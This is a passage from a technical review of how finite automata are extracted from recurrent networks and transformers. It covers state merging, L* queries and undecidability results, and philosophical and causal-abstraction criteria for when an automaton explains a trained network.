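
John Kolen argued in his 1994 paper *Fool's Gold* that such methods can return a finite automaton even when the network does not behave like one. Two hidden vectors in the same cell may move apart later, and the discrete states may come from how the observer divides the space.

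Moore's probabilistic automaton gives a compact example. A single linear unit can compute its acceptance probability with the update h ← (h + x)/2, starting from h = 0, where x is the input bit. If the readout accepts when h is greater than 1/√2, or about 0.707, the language is not regular. But extraction with equal cells and majority votes still produces a DFA every time:

| Cells | The extracted DFA accepts strings that end in | Errors on long random strings |
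|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20.7% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.3% |
| 16 | 11 or 1101 | 2.0% |

Each DFA is easy to interpret, and two of them agree with the network more than 95% of the time, but the network doesn't contain any particular one of them. Using finer cells reduces the errors and also keeps changing the automaton.

Casey's theorem answers the objection for networks that recognise a regular language robustly. In these networks, the regions for different states are separate, so no cell in a fine enough grid overlaps two regions. The theorem does not establish how fine the grid must be or whether a given trained network is robust.

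### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis start with too many states and combine them. They sample a few hundred strings and build a prefix tree, which has one state for every beginning of every sampled string. Each state gets the network's answer for that prefix, yes or no, and the network's hidden vector. The method then merges two states if

- the network gives the same answer at both, and
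- the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, for a small number κ.

The merged state keeps the transitions of both original states. Merging a longer prefix with a shorter one creates a loop, and loops let the automaton handle strings outside the sample. A final minimisation removes redundant states.

The first condition alone is not enough. In the Tomita language of all strings without aaa, the network accepts both the empty string and aa. If the method merged the states for these two strings, the automaton would be back at its start state after aa and would accept aaa. This contradicts Merrill and Tsilivis's claim that the first condition guarantees that merging preserves the network's answers on the sample. Merging only guarantees that sampled strings the network accepts stay accepted, because every path in the tree survives. Their program may not meet even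 this weaker guarantee. For the language of repeated ab, κ = 0.5 produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string, so the program must have dropped some transitions. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but highly redundant, and minimisation reduced it to the right two states.

A guarantee is possible for saturated networks. If each of 100 tanh units is at exactly 1 or −1, two different hidden vectors have a cosine of at most 0.98, so merging with κ = 0.01 combines only identical vectors. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that merging remains safe if the hidden vectors are close enough to saturation. Their formula allows each vector to be up to about 0.03 away from its saturated version, after both are scaled to length 1.

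With 300 sampled strings of ten symbols, the method found the correct DFA for the first six Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it found the correct DFA in three of five runs, and average agreement with the network was 99.62%.

The amount of data needed for extraction depended on how long the network had trained. On the sixth language, the network had perfect accuracy after both two and twenty passes through the training data, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after twenty. For most of the languages, the extracted automaton also had fewer states before minimisation as training went on. This fits van Rossem and Saxe's account of merging, although Merrill and Tsilivis suggest the cause could also be that the weights keep growing and push the units towards saturation.

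### Asking the network questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 learns a DFA without using hidden states, from a teacher who answers two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it is not, the teacher must supply a string that the DFA misclassifies.

L* keeps a table with a row for each of several prefixes and a column for each of several suffixes. An entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Prefixes with different rows are Nerode-inequivalent and need different states, and L* assumes that prefixes with equal rows share a state until a counterexample shows otherwise. For parity, a single column with the empty suffix is enough:

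| Prefix | In the language? | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | first state (start, accepting) |
| 0 | yes | 0 leads from the first state to itself |
| 1 | no | new row, so a second state; 1 leads to it |
| 10 | no | 0 leads from the second state to itself |
| 11 | yes | 1 leads from the second state to the first |

After five membership queries, L* proposes the correct DFA, and the teacher accepts it.

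If the language instead requires the number of 1s to be divisible by 4, the entry for 11 is "no", the same as for 1. L* then proposes a two-state DFA that accepts only strings without 1s. The teacher might answer with the counterexample 1111. L* adds the suffix 11 as a column, which separates the prefixes 1 and 11, because 111 is not in the language and 1111 is. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so if the language's minimal DFA has n states, L* finds it after at most n equivalence queries.

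A trained network can answer membership queries, but not equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answers to equivalence queries by comparing the proposed DFA with a second automaton, which they extract by partitioning the network's hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell. They explore the two automata in parallel. When the automata disagree on a string, the network's classification of that string determines which is wrong. If the proposed DFA is wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the partition is wrong, they split a cell by training a small classifier to separate the conflicting hidden vectors.

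Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the network and the proposed DFA disagree, and concrete runs of the network justify every state. But the method stops when the two automata agree, even if both still differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues point this out, and in one of their experiments the process stopped at a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly.

On the Tomita languages, their method found the correct DFA in under two seconds each time. They also trained 54 networks, both LSTMs and GRUs, on random regular languages, and the method recovered the exact training language from 36 of them.

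Balanced brackets mixed with letters were a harder test because the language is not regular and almost all random strings are outside it. With each counterexample, L* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting. Within 400 seconds, the extracted automata reached a depth of 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With counterexamples from random sampling instead, agreement was 87.12% for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM, with depths of 2 and 3. Automata extracted using k-means with up to 100 clusters approximated balanced brackets only up to depth 3.

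The counterexamples can be useful even when extraction fails. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Extraction soon produced the counterexample "25.net", which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign. After three minutes, L* had built an automaton with 134 states that was still close to random on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA describes what this network had learned.

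### Can an algorithm check the result?

An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two DFAs accept the same strings, whereas for NFAs the problem is PSPACE-complete, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes. This means the NFA problem is as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A network with a fixed number of bits is a DFA, so it can be compared with another DFA in principle, but it usually has far too many states for the comparison to be practical.

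In exact arithmetic, no general algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network accepts the same strings as a given DFA. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that it is undecidable whether an Elman network with ReLU units, rational weights and a sigmoid readout accepts any string at all. An algorithm for equivalence could decide this by comparing the network with a DFA that rejects everything. The result holds for networks that make one update per symbol, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation of Turing machines needs extra computing time.

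The proof starts from the fact that such networks can compute the acceptance probabilities of PFAs. It then turns to Post's correspondence problem, a classical undecidable puzzle. Given a list of pairs of binary strings, is there a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, for which the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together? One PFA can read the sequence and accept with a probability p whose binary digits spell out the joined first strings in reverse, as Moore's automaton does with its input. Another does the same for the second strings, with probability p′. (Each string in the list has to begin with a 1, so that no leading zeros get lost.) From these one can build a PFA that accepts with probability

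r = (p + 1 − p′)/2,

which is 1/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution at that sequence. A further PFA accepts with probability r(1 − r), which reaches 1/4 only if r = 1/2. Deciding whether any string reaches the cut-point 1/4 would therefore solve the puzzle.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for language models. They construct an automaton with one state and one symbol that gives the string aⁿ the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and a recurrent ReLU network that simulates a Turing machine while it reads the a's. The network's probabilities match the automaton's until the machine halts, so the two are equivalent if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. They leave open whether the problem is also undecidable for sigmoid and tanh units.

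Approximate comparison is easier if the network's string probabilities add up to 1, which the undecidability proof does not assume. To find out whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the two models, one can compare strings in order until the probabilities of those checked add up to at least 1 − c in each model. No remaining string can then have a probability above c in either model, so none can differ by more than c. This procedure always terminates but may take very long. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the problem is NP-hard even for strings of bounded length and networks with finite precision.

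In practice, researchers test extracted automata on samples. If an automaton and a network agree on 1,000 random strings, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of strings from the same distribution. The test doesn't show whether they agree on longer strings, and it could miss rare errors such as "25.net".

### Testing a network against a known automaton

If the target automaton is known, one can skip extraction and ask how simple a function can recover the automaton's state from the hidden vector. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) studies this for recurrent networks trained on regular languages. It decodes hidden vectors into states of the minimal DFA and into states of abstractions, coarser automata that merge several DFA states into one. Simple decoders worked well for abstractions that merged small groups of states, but less well for the full DFA. If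 decoding the full DFA fails, either the regions of hidden space that correspond to its states are too complicated for the chosen kind of decoder, or the network makes mistakes.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to develop two tests that need no access to hidden states. If two sequences lead to the same state of the true automaton, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other.

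Checking only the next symbol can miss failures of both kinds. In Connect Four, most columns stay open for most of the game, so a model that ignores every earlier move would still usually choose a legal one. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but often treated routes to the same state as if they led to different states. A map reconstructed from the routes the models generated contained streets that do not exist, and the models performed poorly on detours.

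### Larger alphabets and real data

All three extraction methods need a finite alphabet, preferably a small one. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adapts state merging to inputs that are vectors of real numbers. In a lattice automaton, each transition is labeled with a box, which has one interval per coordinate, and applies to every input inside that box. The user must first divide the possible inputs into finitely many classes. The automaton accepts every sampled string that the network accepts, but the boxes may also make it accept strings that the network rejects.

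Slimi and colleagues report that their extracted automata agreed 100% with the networks on the seven Tomita languages and on seven versions in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one letter and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. Treating these two ranges as the classes makes the second task much like the first, and the extracted automata had the same numbers of states. Perfect agreement on a sample does not prove equivalence. The network for the sixth original language was right on 99.89% of its test strings, while the extracted automaton had the same three states as the correct one, so the strings used to measure agreement probably missed the network's errors.

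*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) applies clustering to real language data. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that also writes output, for example turning "run" and a grammatical tag into "runs". The procedure aligns input and output symbols and trains an Elman network to predict each output symbol. It then clusters the hidden vectors with k-means, and splits a cluster if the same symbol leads from it to different states or outputs. To make extraction easier, the training also includes a penalty that limits how much the network's weight matrices stretch vectors.

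The extracted transducers inflected 76% of unseen words correctly, averaged over 22 languages. Transducers written by linguistics students averaged 90%, and OSTIA, a classical state-merging algorithm that learns directly from the data, averaged 16%. The gap between the extracted and hand-written transducers varied widely by language. For Cebuano both scored 86.5%, although the extracted transducer had 280 states and the hand-written one 30. For Tagalog the extracted transducer scored 38.3%, compared with 77.8% for the hand-written one.

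Scores were lower for predicting pronunciation from spelling, averaging 33% over 15 languages. One reason is that the network reads from left to right, but a letter's sound can depend on what follows, as with the c in "cat" and "cent". These scores measure success on the task rather than agreement with the network, so they do not show how much of the error comes from extraction. Ginn and colleagues also chose their networks and training method to suit extraction, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained for other purposes.

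Extracting an automaton from a large language model is harder. Ginn and colleagues report that attempts to do this with transformers have had mixed success. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier position, so it has no hidden state of fixed size to cluster. L* can be applied to any model because it uses only the model's outputs, but it has to determine the next state for every combination of state and symbol. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an automaton with 1,000 states has 100 million transitions, and each requires at least one membership query.

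## When does an automaton explain how a trained network works?

An automaton can agree with a network on every tested string and still reveal little about how the network works, because almost any network is an automaton in two trivial senses. First, finite precision makes every recurrent network a DFA, usually with an enormous number of states. This was also true before training, so it cannot explain anything the network has learned. Second, almost any network counts as an automaton if we are free to choose which hidden states stand for which automaton states. Philosophers argued about how much this freedom allows long before the current work on trained networks.

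### A rock that runs every automaton

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to a 1988 book that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996) sets out and answers this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

A rock can be mapped onto an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s₁ be the set of total states it passes through in the first minute after 12:00, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇, which ends at 12:07. If A is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other sequence.

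Chalmers objects that an implementation must also get right what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock is in A, it has to move to B however it came to be in A, and the automaton's unvisited states need correct transitions too. Putnam's mapping reproduces only the trace of a single run. (Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends the weaker claim that every open system implements such a trace over a finite period.)

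But this requirement is easier to meet than it seems. Suppose a device has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. If we map each memory state to the automaton state that its input sequence leads to, every transition is correct, including those that never occur. Chalmers concludes that a device implements every automaton with the same outputs if it has an input memory and a dial, whose spare states we can map to automaton states that no input reaches. For example, a device that records its inputs and always outputs 0 would implement an automaton that tests each input for primality and then outputs 0 whatever the result.

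A network can have an input memory too. In exact arithmetic, Moore's update h ← (h + x)/2 records the string in the digits of h, apart from leading zeros. A decoder that counts the 1s among these digits modulo 2 gives the parity automaton, and one that counts modulo 4 gives the four-state version. Both decoders satisfy the condition for state-preserving simulation, although the update only stores the input and the decoder does all the counting.

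Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a vector of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The components must also behave correctly in new combinations, so a false implementation works only if every component records all the others. With three components, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. This growth rules out rocks, but Chalmers admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict. Trained networks, for example, often spread several variables over the same units.

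### Interventions

The modern version of Chalmers's account is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose as a definition of implementation. It requires a map τ from the network's states to the variables of an algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

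τ(Run(network after intervention i)) = Run(algorithm after intervention ω(i)).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The usual test is an interchange intervention. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of its internal values, and inserts them while the network processes another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the corresponding intervention.

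Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that has four binary inputs. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. The output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even, so the circuit is a parity tree with two levels. On 1101, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. On 1100, B₂ is 1, and inserting that value into the run on 1101 should change the output to 1.

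A second circuit gives the same answers by a different method. Its variable D₁ also compares the first two inputs, but D₂ computes the parity of all four inputs directly and the output copies D₂, so changing D₁ does not affect the output. A suitable redescription still turns this circuit into the tree, because comparing D₁ with D₂ always gives the value of B₂. To set B₁ to 1 under this redescription, the experimenter must fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that compares only the last two inputs. The intervention therefore adds a step that the circuit lacks. Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation in a minimal sense but agree that it need not explain anything.

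In a recurrent network, replacing the whole hidden vector is also a weak test. If the network has read 11 and its hidden vector is replaced with the one it would have after reading 10, it will continue exactly as if it had read 10. The experiment therefore only checks the network's answers on strings that join the start of one input to the end of another. Replacing only the part of the vector that supposedly holds the state is more informative.

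### When any mapping is allowed

To find a variable that is spread over many units, researchers apply an invertible map to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and map back. Usually the map is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any invertible map and proved that the test then becomes trivial. A perfect alignment exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task if these conditions hold:

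- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second condition is Chalmers's input memory in another form. Because the activations identify the input, the map can assign them the values that the algorithm's variables take on that input. After a swap, it can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. Minsky's parity network does not meet this condition, because it sends infinitely many strings to the same hidden vector. But Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly initialised transformers meet it almost surely if their weights and activations are real numbers.

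Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, as in the circuit above. With a rotation, the alignment with the two-step algorithm was much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where those results were kept. Flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

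The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models. The model reads a sentence in which two people are introduced and one later gives something to the other, and it must name the recipient. Non-linear maps aligned randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly with an algorithm for this task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map achieved near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

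The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which random models do not, so in these experiments the map itself must have performed much of the computation. The map also failed when the test sentences contained different names from those used to fit it.

### What an explanatory automaton needs

These results suggest four requirements for an automaton that is supposed to explain a network:

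- **Few states.** The automaton must be much smaller than the list of strings it accounts for.
- **A simple mapping.** The mapping from hidden states to automaton states must not do the computation itself. It should work much worse on an untrained network.
- **Success under intervention.** Replacing the part of the network that supposedly holds the state must change later answers as the automaton predicts.
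- **Agreement on longer strings.** The automaton must still match the network on strings longer than those used to find the mapping.

A simple encoding can be non-linear. In Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, a single number encodes an entire stack, and no linear function of that number gives the second entry. Geiger and colleagues report that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences learned a somewhat similar encoding, in which a vector's magnitude indicates a symbol's position. The researchers know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

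Minsky's parity network meets all four requirements. The automaton has two states, and adding the outputs of the units (odd, 0) and (odd, 1) shows which state the network is in. Suppose the network has read the first two symbols of 1101 and is in the even state. If we replace its hidden vector (0, 1, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 0, 1), a code for "odd", the remaining symbols 0 and 1 take it to (0, 0, 1, 0) and then back to (0, 1, 0, 0). The network now accepts, as the automaton would from "odd". With four codes and two symbols, there are only eight transitions to check, and checking them covers every such replacement and every string length.

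The evidence is less complete for a trained network. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network on parity that stayed accurate on strings far longer than those in its training set. The automaton they extracted reduces to the two-state parity automaton, and the mapping from hidden vectors to states grouped only nearly identical vectors. Replacing a whole hidden vector with one from another string should therefore also produce the behaviour the automaton predicts, because it amounts to splicing the two strings. Changing the hidden vector only along the direction that separates "even" from "odd" would be a stronger test. Other networks in the same study fitted only the training strings. One could also label their hidden vectors "even" and "odd" on those strings, but the parity automaton would wrongly predict their behaviour on longer ones.

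### How transformers track permutations

In a transformer, each position has its own vector in every layer, so there is more than one way to arrive at the automaton's state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models trained to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 permutations. They compared four possible algorithms, which differ in how quickly the correct states should appear from layer to layer:

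| Algorithm | What the vector at position t holds after layer l | States available after 3 layers | After 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | the state, if t is at most l + 1 | 4 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Constant depth | the state, once l reaches a fixed number | none or all | none or all |
| Associative | the combined effect of the last 2ˡ permutations | 8 of 100 | all |
| Parity first | whether the total permutation is even or odd, with the rest as in the associative algorithm | 8 of 100 | all |

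Li and colleagues looked for these patterns with linear probes, which estimate the state from a layer's vectors, and with interventions. They changed the first permutation in the input, which changed the final answer. Then they restored the original vectors for the first t positions in one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. The number of positions they need to restore should grow by one with each layer if the model composes permutations step by step, and double with each layer if it uses the associative algorithm.

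In both tests, some models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-first pattern. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, which could hardly have covered the whole sequence in their main model, Pythia-160M, because it has only 12 layers. They also did not find the constant-depth algorithm, although it exists for three objects.

A model that uses the associative algorithm can give all of an automaton's answers without stepping through its states. To find the state after eight permutations, it combines the state after four with the combined effect of the fifth through eighth. It also computes the state after seven, but does not use that state to find the state after eight. A probe of the last layer would read off all eight states in order, as if the model had stepped through them, but replacing the seventh state in that layer would leave the eighth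 unchanged. As in the tree construction, the intermediate results used to compute later states are maps from states to states.

Models that used the associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences. As sequences grew longer, parity-first models began to confuse the states while still getting their parity right. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned, so even complete success on a task does not determine the mechanism. Li and colleagues could also steer the choice through initial training. Models first trained from scratch to predict parity learned the parity-first algorithm, while those first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative one.

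Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model uses the corresponding algorithm. The real mechanism is probably more complicated. Their evidence against step-by-step simulation is stronger than their evidence for any exact account of what the model does instead.

### Models that write down each state

A transformer does have to proceed in steps if it writes out the state after each symbol and reads it back. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained small models to do this for three 60-element groups, including A₅. At each step the model receives the whole input sequence and the states written so far, and has to write the next one.

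To find the relevant parts of the model for A₅, Zhang and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different prompt. The next state depended mainly on the feedforward parts of the late layers, at the position of the last written state. Neurons there responded to combinations of a previous state and an input. Of the 3,600 possible combinations, 60 lead to each new state. In the last layer, they could assign 90.0% of the neurons to a particular new state, and 15.5% matched the right set of 60 combinations exactly. In the two layers before it, they could assign 79.6% and 38.7%. Prompts that led to the same state activated almost the same neurons, whatever the previous state and input, while prompts that led to different states activated almost entirely different ones.

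This looks much like a transition table, and an intervention on the written states supports that reading. Falsifying earlier states had almost no effect, but falsifying the most recent one reduced accuracy on the next state to 0.017. The model therefore depends on the latest state, as an automaton would. It is less clear whether the model then follows the automaton's transition from the false state, because guessing at random among sixty states would also give an accuracy of 0.017. Counting how often the model writes the successor of the false state would be a better test.

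The mechanism also depends on the training data. After training on examples with false states, the model's accuracy in this test rose to 0.896, so it must have learned to recover the true state from somewhere other than the last written state. When the training data sometimes skipped steps, a probe could read the next three states.

The models fail the requirement about longer strings. After training on sequences of up to 20 symbols, they got 99% of sequences completely right at length 20, but only 52.7% at length 23, 8.8% at length 25 and none at length 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths. The automaton's transition table is the same at every length, so the fault may lie in how the model finds the next input symbol. Zhang and colleagues saw attention heads that bring this symbol to the position of the last written state. The automaton doesn't describe how the model locates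 the symbol, only which state should follow once it has.

### Beliefs about hidden states

If a probabilistic automaton generates the data, the string so far usually doesn't determine which state the automaton is in. The best a model predicting the next symbol can do is track a belief state, a vector with the probability of each state given that string. The pair (0.988, 0.012) calculated earlier for the string abb is an example. The belief state contains everything in the string that is relevant to predicting later symbols.

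When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) compared this predicted pattern with the vectors inside trained transformers. A linear projection of the final vectors onto a plane closely reproduced the fractal, although the models were trained only on strings, without the hidden states.

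This evidence depends on the projection being linear. In Moore's automaton, the probability vector records the input, so any network that stores its input also contains the belief state in some form. A sufficiently flexible map could produce the fractal from such a network, but a linear projection can only rotate, stretch or flatten what is already there. Even a linear projection shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, one would have to move a vector from one belief state to another and check that the predictions for the following symbols change accordingly.

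Belief states also make the requirement of few states harder to apply. The generating automaton may have only three states, while the model moves through infinitely many possible beliefs. The explanation is still short because the three-state automaton determines every belief and every update.

### For and against automata as explanations

One argument for automata is that they leave out irrelevant detail. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that swapping two neurons changes a network's weights but not its algorithm, and that the geometry of hidden states can vary greatly between architectures trained on the same task. An automaton stays the same under such changes, and it makes definite predictions about untested strings. Geiger and colleagues regard this kind of prediction as the mark of a good explanation. They cite Huang and others (2025), where causal variables found with linear maps helped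 to predict how models would behave on new variants of a task.

An automaton can also explain a network that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm on all inputs but one. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception matches the network perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler one may be the better explanation. We can say that the network misrepresents that input only if we compare it with the simpler algorithm.

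The main argument against automata as explanations is that their states have no parts. Chalmers calls such a description "an unenlightening sequence of monadic states" and prefers states with components. For example, the minimal DFA for the nested-bracket network has over a million states, while a description in terms of four slots that shift up and down predicts the same behaviour in a few sentences. Researchers can also use the slots to design more specific interventions, such as changing the type of the second-innermost bracket and checking that only the matching closing bracket changes.

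The automaton correctly specifies the permutation models' task, but it does not determine whether a model composes permutations in blocks or computes their parity first. The algorithm a model uses affects how it fails on long sequences, so an explanation of those failures has to include the algorithm as well as the automaton.
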